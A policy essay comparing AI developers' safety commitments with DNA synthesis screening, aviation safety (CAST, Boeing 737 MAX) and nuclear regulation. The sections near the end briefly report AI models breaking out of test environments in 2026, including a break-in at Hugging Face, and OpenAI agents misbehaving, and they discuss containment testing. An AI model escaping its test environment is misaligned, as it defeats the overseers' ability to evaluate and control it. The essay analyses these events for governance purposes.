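Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one of them, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines in the United States. The bill provides for audits and randomly timed tests. A supplier that failed one would get a grace period to fix the problem before facing a lawsuit.

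The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A House bill, introduced on 31 August, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). Neither had passed by mid-November. Both will expire when this Congress ends at the start of January 2027 unless they pass first, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

The House passed a milder bill on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says that the bill strengthens biosecurity "without regulation", by supporting voluntary standards. Better standards would help, but suppliers that ignore the existing ones could ignore the new ones too.

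California went further with AB 1864, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law requires every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state to follow the 2024 federal framework. It turns each "should" in the framework into a legal requirement and applies only the September 2024 version (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864*, 2026). The federal government replaced that version five weeks after the signing, so a supplier in California may have to follow both the old framework under state law and the new policy to keep its federally funded customers.

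| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | California's AB 1864 | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sales it covers | Those to federally funded researchers | Those to federally funded researchers | All sales and production in California | All sales in the United States |
| Who checks | The supplier itself | NIST | The state attorney general | Auditors and testers under Commerce Department rules |
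| Consequence of a breach | Mainly lost customers | Lost funding for the buyer, for up to five years | Up to $5,000 a day | Up to $750,000 for a company |
| State of play in early December 2026 | Replaced | Phasing in until October 2027 | Signed into law | In committee |

California's fine is small but may be large enough to make skipping customer checks unprofitable. Suppose a supplier skips checks on 10,000 customers a year and saves about $140,000, based on the cost of human reviewers. If the state catches one in four companies that do this, the fine has to exceed $560,000 to outweigh the saving. At the maximum rate, the fine would reach that level after 113 days. With AI-assisted checks, the saving is only $11,800 and ten days would be enough. The attorney general would still have to discover the breach, and a court could set a lower penalty. But the law's penalties are much closer to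 the cost of compliance than those in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

AB 1864 also requires each supplier to post its attestation on a public website, which helps customers and officials hold the supplier to it. IFP, however, warns against public lists of companies that screen, because they also reveal which companies don't, and it would prefer to leave would-be attackers unsure. Public accountability conflicts with security here, much as it does when AI companies describe how they protect their model weights. Compulsory screening reduces the conflict, since a list that includes every supplier doesn't help attackers find one that doesn't screen. Confidential tests by a government body would also let someone outside the industry check suppliers' screening.

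### Why some suppliers want to be regulated

Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill in 2021 that would have required suppliers to either join the consortium or meet its standard. He objected to how it funded the programme and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. In 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition to AB 1864 by its deadline, and the Assembly gave the bill final approval by 77 votes to none.

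In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping compulsory. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI is a think tank that helped organise the letter.

The manufacturers support a law mainly because it would make their rivals pay for screening too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said that many leading American companies already follow standards like those in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, so it would cost them little. One careless company could also ruin the reputation they all share. The letter also includes a request for a single national standard, which would spare them different rules in every state.

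Some of this is self-interest. A large supplier can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, so strict rules may hurt its smaller competitors more. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, among the dangers for screening policy. But the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would expose the companies that support it to random tests, public lawsuits and damages. If they had only wanted to look responsible, they could have stopped at the consortium's voluntary promise.

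The AI executives' signatures are weaker evidence of commitment. Compulsory DNA screening would reduce one of the dangers their own models may increase, but DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for it. Anthropic also supported AB 1864, which puts no duties on AI companies.

Compulsory screening may also be spreading abroad. According to IFP, the European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and Britain has named compulsory screening a priority. An analysis cited by IFP estimates that every £1 Britain spent on screening would bring £3.50 in benefits, or £150 million a year after costs, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The estimate depends heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how many attempts screening would stop, and nobody knows either figure well.

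China has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, more than any other country. IFP says China's leading suppliers have already taken significant steps, and some belong to the consortium. American rules can affect these suppliers only if they want to sell to American customers.

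## Aviation: shared safety data and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike DNA suppliers, American airlines and aircraft makers have long had a strong regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft or shut down an airline. Under the FAA, competing airlines voluntarily pooled their safety data, and fatal accidents became much rarer. But Boeing, under the same regulator, hid important facts about its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

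### Confidential reporting

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood air traffic control and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

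The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can use it to report mistakes and hazards confidentially. The FAA pays for the system and offers people limited immunity from its penalties if they report. But NASA runs the system and holds the reports. NASA cannot punish anyone in aviation, which is why *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* calls it an "honest broker".

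NASA has collected more than 1.4 million reports, issued more than 6,000 safety alerts and never revealed who sent a report. This is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

In the late 1990s the FAA began to support similar programmes inside airlines. An employee's report goes to a committee, usually an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety*. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) explains that the agency does not take enforcement action when a company finds a violation, discloses it and promptly corrects the cause.

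The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example from 2017, when an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway. The crew reported the mistake and said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix the problem before it confused anyone else.

Immunity can also protect people who don't deserve it. A government audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), followed an FAA inspector's complaint that one of these committees had accepted a report about a fatal accident. Congress nevertheless strengthened the programme in 2018 by telling committees to presume that employees' reports qualify.

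The protection matters to pilots because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. These reports are voluntary, unlike the incident reports that California requires from AI developers, but they still depend on people having reason to fear the regulator.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. In February 1997, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, or CAST, formed that year to meet that goal. Its members included airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA and NASA.

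Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, described it in AeroSafety World (2007). The team began with the accidents that killed the most people, such as those in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Specialists reconstructed ten of these accidents step by step and listed 106 changes that might have prevented them. They scored each change for effectiveness, and a second group examined whether it was practical and affordable. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 safety projects.

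Whether CAST met its goal depends on the measure:

| Measure | Reduction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident rate | About 65% | September 1997 to September 2007 |
| Fatality risk, estimated from CAST's projects | 73% | By September 2007 |
| Fatal accident rate, five-year averages | 82% | 1996 to 2007 |
| Fatality risk | 83% | 1998 to 2008 |

The 65% figure comes from Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007), the 82% figure from an overview by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team itself, and the 83% figure from the FAA.

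Fatality risk is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident. The ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, from the United Nations aviation agency, shows how to calculate it:

Fatality risk = (sum of the share of people on board who died in each accident) ÷ (number of flights)

From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 62 fatal accidents in about 118 million flights. If each accident is weighted by the share of people on board who died, so that a crash that kills 5 out of 100 counts as 0.05, these accidents were equivalent to 43.9 crashes with no survivors. The risk of dying was therefore about one in 2.7 million per flight.

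The 73% is an estimated reduction in risk, not a count of crashes. CAST's analysts weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much of that risk the team's projects would remove. Its accuracy therefore depends on their judgement of how well each project works.

The 82% fall is based on actual accidents, but its starting point includes the unusually bad years that led to CAST. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more typical ones. In *Measure for Measure*, the statistician Barnett (2007) noted that experts disagreed on how best to measure the risk of flying.

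CAST's contribution is as hard to isolate as that of INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, because almost the whole industry took part. The FAA partly credits new aircraft and regulations for the improvement in safety. Even by the least favourable figure, the improvement was large, and it lasted. The FAA reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years.

### Why airlines shared data with rivals

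By 1997, a series of crashes had made the public doubt the safety of flying in general, a problem that all airlines shared. Bozin writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union began coordinating their safety work that January, before the White House commission announced its goal.

They also reduced the risk to themselves of sharing data. Nobody may pass on sensitive data given to CAST unless the owner agrees. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began to combine airlines' data in a larger system, which by 2018 covered operators of 99% of American airline flights. An official told the Flight Safety Foundation that analysts use it to study the aviation system as a whole, not to compare airlines or crews. An airline can therefore report a problem without giving its competitors material for their advertising.

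In one case the pooled data showed that ground-collision alarms sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust them. CAST developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms fell.

CAST also expected its safety plan to save money. It estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that the plan would reduce this to $32 per flight. The plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years, about $42 million a year, and save more than $670 million a year. These are CAST's own estimates, but the savings would have to be overstated by a factor of about 16 for the plan to lose money. CAST also rejected projects that cost too much for the safety they offered, so its record does not show that airlines would voluntarily make expensive sacrifices.

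Airlines have a further reason to cooperate because FAA inspectors can increase surveillance of an airline that ignores a risk CAST has identified. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary initiatives can help make AI safer, but in both industries a regulator backed the initiatives.

Sharing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Air Freight News reported that accident investigators had counted more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since 2021. The FAA, unlike the airlines, had the authority to move the helicopter routes, and lawmakers from both parties asked why it had failed to act for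 years.

### Boeing employees working for the FAA

The FAA approves every new aircraft design but has never had enough engineers to check all the details itself. For decades Congress has let it delegate some of this work. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which its own employees can approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

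More than 1,000 Boeing employees do this work. In this role, they legally represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing, but Boeing still pays them and controls their careers. Delegation makes sense because the people who know a design best usually work for the manufacturer. It fails if they are afraid to report problems, or if the company keeps the FAA from learning about them.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

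The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

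The House Transportation Committee published its investigation in September 2020. It found that Boeing had known of serious problems years before the crashes:

| Year | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million back per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training |
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic; the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
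| 2013 | Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS as part of an older system because calling it new might mean more certification work and training; an employee acting for the FAA agreed |
| 2016 | In an internal survey, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who responded reported undue pressure |

The FAA had failures of its own. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian crash came about three months after that analysis.

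Boeing's motive was mainly commercial. It was competing with Airbus for customers who wanted a new aircraft that their pilots could fly without expensive retraining.

### The 2021 agreement with the Justice Department

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to court documents, two Boeing technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training requirements. One of the two had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than Boeing had told the group. The group left MCAS out of its report, so airlines' manuals and training did not cover it.

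The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing would strengthen its compliance programme to prevent and detect fraud, including fraud against regulators, report to the department on its progress, and commit no further felonies. It also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion |
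| Fund for the victims' families | $500 million |

The agreement didn't require an independent monitor because the department judged that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. As a result, the department relied heavily on Boeing's own reports about whether it was keeping its promises.

The criminal fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the fine alone would not deter a company with a fair chance of escaping detection. The compensation made the total much larger, but Boeing owed most of it because aircraft had crashed and airlines had lost the use of their fleets. If the same deception had caused no accident, Boeing would have paid far less under the agreement, or the department might never have discovered the offence.

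### The 2024 expert panel

In 2020 Congress had also ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture (Koenig, 2024). The resulting report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in February 2024. The panel had spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysing seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and conducting more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It met Boeing employees, from production workers to senior executives, at six company locations.

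The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's documents described safety as its foremost concern, but the panel saw no objective evidence of a matching commitment. Many employees did not know what Boeing's safety programmes were for, and those who did often doubted the programmes would last.

The panel did not accuse Boeing of doing nothing. Boeing had introduced many measures since the crashes, but they worked less well than the company's descriptions suggested:

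| What Boeing introduced | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, a channel for confidential reports | Employees doubted that it kept them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
| A separate reporting structure for employees acting for the FAA | It reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but salaries and layoff rankings still left room for it |
| Safety training for all employees | Boeing counted who had finished the training, not what they had learned |
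| Product safety as a factor in executives' bonuses | It made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |

The preference for telling a manager could be a good sign, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns. A manager might also have to investigate a report from within their own chain of command. Some employees acting for the FAA said their bosses treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested after they raised concerns about interference.

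The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not study another aircraft maker, so it cannot show whether Boeing's employees trust their managers less than employees elsewhere do. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. One panel member managed the FAA office responsible for certifying Boeing's aircraft and so had a stake in how the FAA was portrayed. The panel still criticised the FAA, including its managers' practice of making agreements with Boeing that overruled the staff closest to the work.

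Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps to foster a safety culture" but had more work to do, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one.

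### A voluntary safety system and a compulsory one

The panel's history of Boeing's safety management system offers a rare chance to compare a promise with a rule. A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 Boeing told the FAA that it expected little benefit from a formal system and that companies should ideally adopt one voluntarily. In 2015, as part of a settlement with the FAA, it promised to introduce one. The FAA accepted Boeing's system in 2020, after both crashes.

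Also in 2015, the FAA ordered scheduled airlines to have such a system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. The FAA's rule seems to have worked faster than Boeing's pledge, though the comparison is imperfect because designing aircraft differs from flying them and many airlines had probably started early.

The FAA's acceptance of Boeing's safety management system (SMS) also proved to be a poor indicator of how the system worked in practice. Boeing's procedures met international standards on paper, but four years later many employees could not explain their part in the system. A Senate Commerce Committee statement on the panel's findings called for "a real SMS with teeth". The FAA extended its SMS rule to aircraft manufacturers in April 2024.

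### The breach and the end of the criminal case

On 5 January 2024, two days before the Justice Department agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing.

That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing replied that it believed it had honoured the agreement. The missing bolts did not in themselves prove a breach, because the agreement concerned fraud, not workmanship. But the accident drew attention to Boeing just before the charge would have been dropped.

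The case then changed direction several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to how the department would choose the monitor and to the court's limited role |
| May 2025 | The department agreed not to prosecute; Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and hire its own compliance consultant |
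| November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the case at the department's request |

O'Connor disagreed with dropping the case but felt obliged to do so, according to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025). The government had accused Boeing of breaking the agreement that first spared it a trial, but then accepted new promises instead of taking the company to court. Boeing paid more than it would have if it had kept the first agreement, but it avoided a conviction and the court-approved monitor that might have shown outsiders whether its conduct had changed.

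Civil cases against Boeing have had mixed results. Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* that in August 2026 Boeing admitted full responsibility in an American courtroom for the Ethiopian crash. An appeals court reversed a decision that let investors sue as a group over the alleged concealment of safety problems (Law360, *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*). A Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit over directors' and officers' responsibility for the problems that led to the door panel accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

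### What the regulator changed

The FAA's most powerful penalty was grounding the MAX in March 2019, after most other major regulators had done so. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the 2021 criminal fine. During that time, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. It also accepted simulator training for pilots, an expense it had tried hard to avoid. The FAA obtained these safeguards only after the two crashes, which they would probably have prevented.

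Changing how people at Boeing behaved was harder. After the door panel accident, the FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and it kept that limit until October 2025, when it allowed an increase to 42. The limit put pressure on Boeing to fix its factories, because it could not deliver more aircraft until the FAA was satisfied.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is correct, the commercial pressure that investigators described in 2020 was still present, although at least one employee resisted it.

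In 2019, the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft. It returned part of that authority the same month it proposed the fines, with Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing's staff consistently find fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors, the agency will have a reason to take the authority back.

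## Whether the gap is unusually large for AI developers

The gap between commitments and action is unusually large for AI developers when judged against the danger their own leaders describe. It looks more ordinary when compared with older industries at a similar stage of development. AI developers now face much weaker outside oversight than nuclear plants and airlines do, although chemical manufacturers and DNA suppliers also went many years with very little.

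### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Promise | Outside check | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Prospect of legislation | Eight kinds of safety measure | Researchers reading public documents | Bad publicity | Average score just over half, but 17% on securing model weights |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | An international summit | A published safety framework | Nonprofits reading the frameworks | Bad publicity | Ten of the original sixteen companies published one |
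| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 | The company's own concern | No dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Very little until 2026 | Criticism | Stricter safeguards in 2025; promise withdrawn in 2026 |
| OpenAI's promises, 2023 | The company's own concern | Computing power for safety research, nonprofit control, no unsafe releases | Journalists, former staff and METR | Bad publicity and lost staff | Research team reportedly starved of computing power; one model slowed and another shelved in 2026 |
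| New laws and the White House accord, 2025–26 | Rapid progress, then security incidents | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | EU AI Office, state officials, auditors the companies hire | From nothing to 3% of turnover | Requests for information; no publicly known fine |
| Nuclear power, from 1979 | Three Mile Island | Inspections by other operators | INPO and the NRC | Loss of insurance, closure | Far fewer emergency shutdowns; a near miss in 2002 |
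| Chemicals, from 1988 | Bhopal | More than 100 management practices | No compulsory audits until 2005 | Very little | No good evidence of lower pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
| Biotechnology, from 1974 | Scientists' own warning | A pause on some experiments; later, screening of DNA orders | None for the pause; test purchases for screening | Lost grants for scientists, little for DNA suppliers | The pause held; 36 of 38 suppliers shipped test fragments |
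| Aviation, from 1997 | A series of crashes | Shared safety data | The FAA | Fines, grounding | Fatal accident rate down by 65–82%; Boeing hid faults in the 737 MAX |

Nuclear operators and airlines have the best long-term results, and both had a regulator that could shut them down. Biologists kept their 1974 promise without one, but their pause was short and they gave up little. A strong regulator does not guarantee success, as Boeing showed.

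The five AI rows are not independent evidence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in most of them, and the events they cover all happened within about three years. A few companies under the same competitive pressure could produce a similar result each time.

### What AI leaders say about the risk

In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind.

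Some people in the field have also given numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected these:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
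| Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom", loosely defined |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", loosely defined |

Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Only Hubinger's estimate has a clear time limit.

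Hubinger gave it in September 2026, after another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The same week, Paul Christiano, who also expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

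*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports, however, that Hubinger considers the current risk low. The 10% estimate is about future AI, so Anthropic can consistently believe that its present safeguards suit its present models and that later models may be extremely dangerous. The preparation for those later models is hard to defend, because the companies are trying to build them without a plan that their own specialists consider adequate.

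Older industries mostly played down their dangers. Before Three Mile Island, utilities assured the public that a serious accident was extremely unlikely, and Boeing staff proposed describing the 737 MAX's new software as part of an older system. The biologists of 1974 are the closest parallel to today's AI leaders because they also warned publicly before anyone had been hurt. However, they stopped the experiments that worried them, while AI developers have carried on.

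### Comparing the estimates with nuclear safety limits

If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10%, and the annual chance is constant, then the annual chance is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

American regulators require reactor operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the risk of a large release of radiation below 1 in a million, according to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

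The United States has roughly 100 reactors. If every one of them were exactly at the limit, the risks would compare with Hubinger's estimate like this:

| Event | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI, at 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 10% |
| Core damage in at least one of 100 reactors | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Large release from at least one of 100 reactors | 0.01% | 0.1% |

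The figures in the first two rows are almost the same, but they refer to different harms. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but little radiation escaped. A large release of radiation is a better comparison because it could kill members of the public. The AI figure is about 100 times higher than the limit for a large release.

The difference is much larger once the number of possible deaths is included. If a large release eventually killed, say, 10,000 people, one hundred reactors at the limit would cause an average of one death a year from such accidents. A 1% annual chance of killing all eight billion people would cause an average of 80 million deaths a year. If Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the average would still be 80,000.

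So anyone who thinks the risk is even a small fraction of these estimates should want AI developers to take much stronger precautions than reactor operators do. By this comparison, the gap between AI developers' stated concern and their actions is unusually large.

### Forecasts and engineering estimates

The comparison has a serious weakness because the two kinds of number come from very different methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how nuclear analysts calculate theirs by mapping out thousands of ways an accident could unfold, then assigning a probability to each step using operating history, component tests and expert judgement.

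An invented example shows the method. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails one time in 50, and staff fail to restore power in time one time in ten. The annual chance of all this happening together is:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000

Analysts add up the results for all the sequences that damage the core. Other engineers can challenge any step, for example by showing that the generators fail more often than the analysts assumed.

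Nobody can break down Hubinger's 10% in this way. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Engineering estimates can also be badly wrong. If a flaw made both generators in the example always fail together, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times higher. At Fukushima, a single tsunami cut off the power that three reactors needed for cooling. Up to about 2009, American reactors had one major accident in roughly 3,400 reactor-years. That rate is also worse than the limit for core damage, although a single accident is weak evidence.

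The uncertainty makes the calculation less reliable, but it is not much of a defence for the developers. A reactor operator who could only guess at the risk of a meltdown would not get a licence, because the operator has to show that the plant is safe. AI developers do not have to show that a more capable model is safe before they build it.

Nuclear engineers also use deterministic safety analysis, which requires no probabilities. They assume that particular failures will happen and check that the plant can withstand them. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model will try to break out of its test environment and check whether the environment contains it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that at least one of OpenAI's test environments failed to contain a model.

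### AI and older industries at the same age

Industries often get strict safety rules only after people have died. Behrens and Özcan note, for example, that the US government had no safety guidelines for its own dams until 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. The thalidomide scandal of the 1950s and 1960s helped bring about modern drug regulation. In aviation, decades of accidents and rapid growth led to the 1944 international agreement that created today's system of global standards.

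By this standard, AI developers are doing reasonably well. Chemical manufacturers had no common safety programme when the Bhopal plant leaked in 1984. In 1988, American laws still covered only 13% of the activities in the programme that manufacturers eventually adopted. Several AI companies published safety frameworks before any known AI catastrophe, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

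The comparison with nuclear power is mixed. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry already had a federal regulator that could close plants, and AI developers in the United States still have no equivalent. But the nuclear industry was slower than AI developers to respond to a warning. After a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, operators at Three Mile Island had still not received clearer instructions 18 months later. After their models broke out of tests in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, PBS reported. However, OpenAI's agents had already misbehaved in May and June.

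Biotechnology was faster than AI at first. Scientists paused their riskiest work within a few years of learning to combine DNA, and the US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. Commercial biotechnology was much slower. The government did not tie research funding to DNA screening until 2024, 22 years after scientists announced a synthetic poliovirus.

The early start on AI rules may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate the most advanced models, out of concern that regulation would hold back AI.

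Judging an industry by its age also has a deeper problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer note in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was invented. Society could learn slowly because car crashes were never going to end civilisation. If AI leaders are right about the risk of extinction, their industry cannot count on learning from its first disaster, so being no worse than chemical manufacturers were in 1984 is a very low standard.

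### Present practice

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In the other four industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within the limit. AI developers mostly set their own limits, which the study calls an "inversion" of normal oversight. Its account of AI dates from October 2024, and the EU has gained enforcement powers since then. This is roughly the position in December 2026:

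| Question | American nuclear plants | American aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The NRC | The FAA | Mostly each company |
| What must the company show first? | That the plant meets the NRC's limits | That the aircraft meets FAA standards | In the EU, that it has assessed and reduced severe risks |
| Who inspects? | The NRC and INPO | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' own staff | Evaluators the company invites; the EU's AI Office can demand information |
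| Who can stop it? | The NRC | The FAA | The AI Office, within the European market; no federal regulator in the United States |

The quality of the companies' risk analysis also differs. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which tests an established engineering method for finding hazards, says that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method. Such a method makes staff work through each part of a system and ask how it could fail, so finding a danger depends less on whether someone at a workshop thinks of it.

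Collman and colleagues read five companies' frameworks in 2025 and found that none provided for estimating any probabilities or stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimated probability of catastrophic failure and the probability at which it would stop. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find unrecorded risks, which managers must then either reduce or formally accept.

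The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published their critique, has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the three writers consider disaster very likely. They suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because an honest figure would alarm investors and politicians. That is speculation, and a company might also reasonably think that a made-up figure would mislead people. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits than the American one. It requires operators to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. AI developers could make a similar case without claiming to know the probability of extinction.

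Collman and colleagues also noticed that by March 2025 Anthropic had deleted its original commitment to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause" in training if one became necessary. A company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it much harder to stop. The deletion came almost a year before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. None of the other companies' frameworks had included a promise to plan and budget for one.

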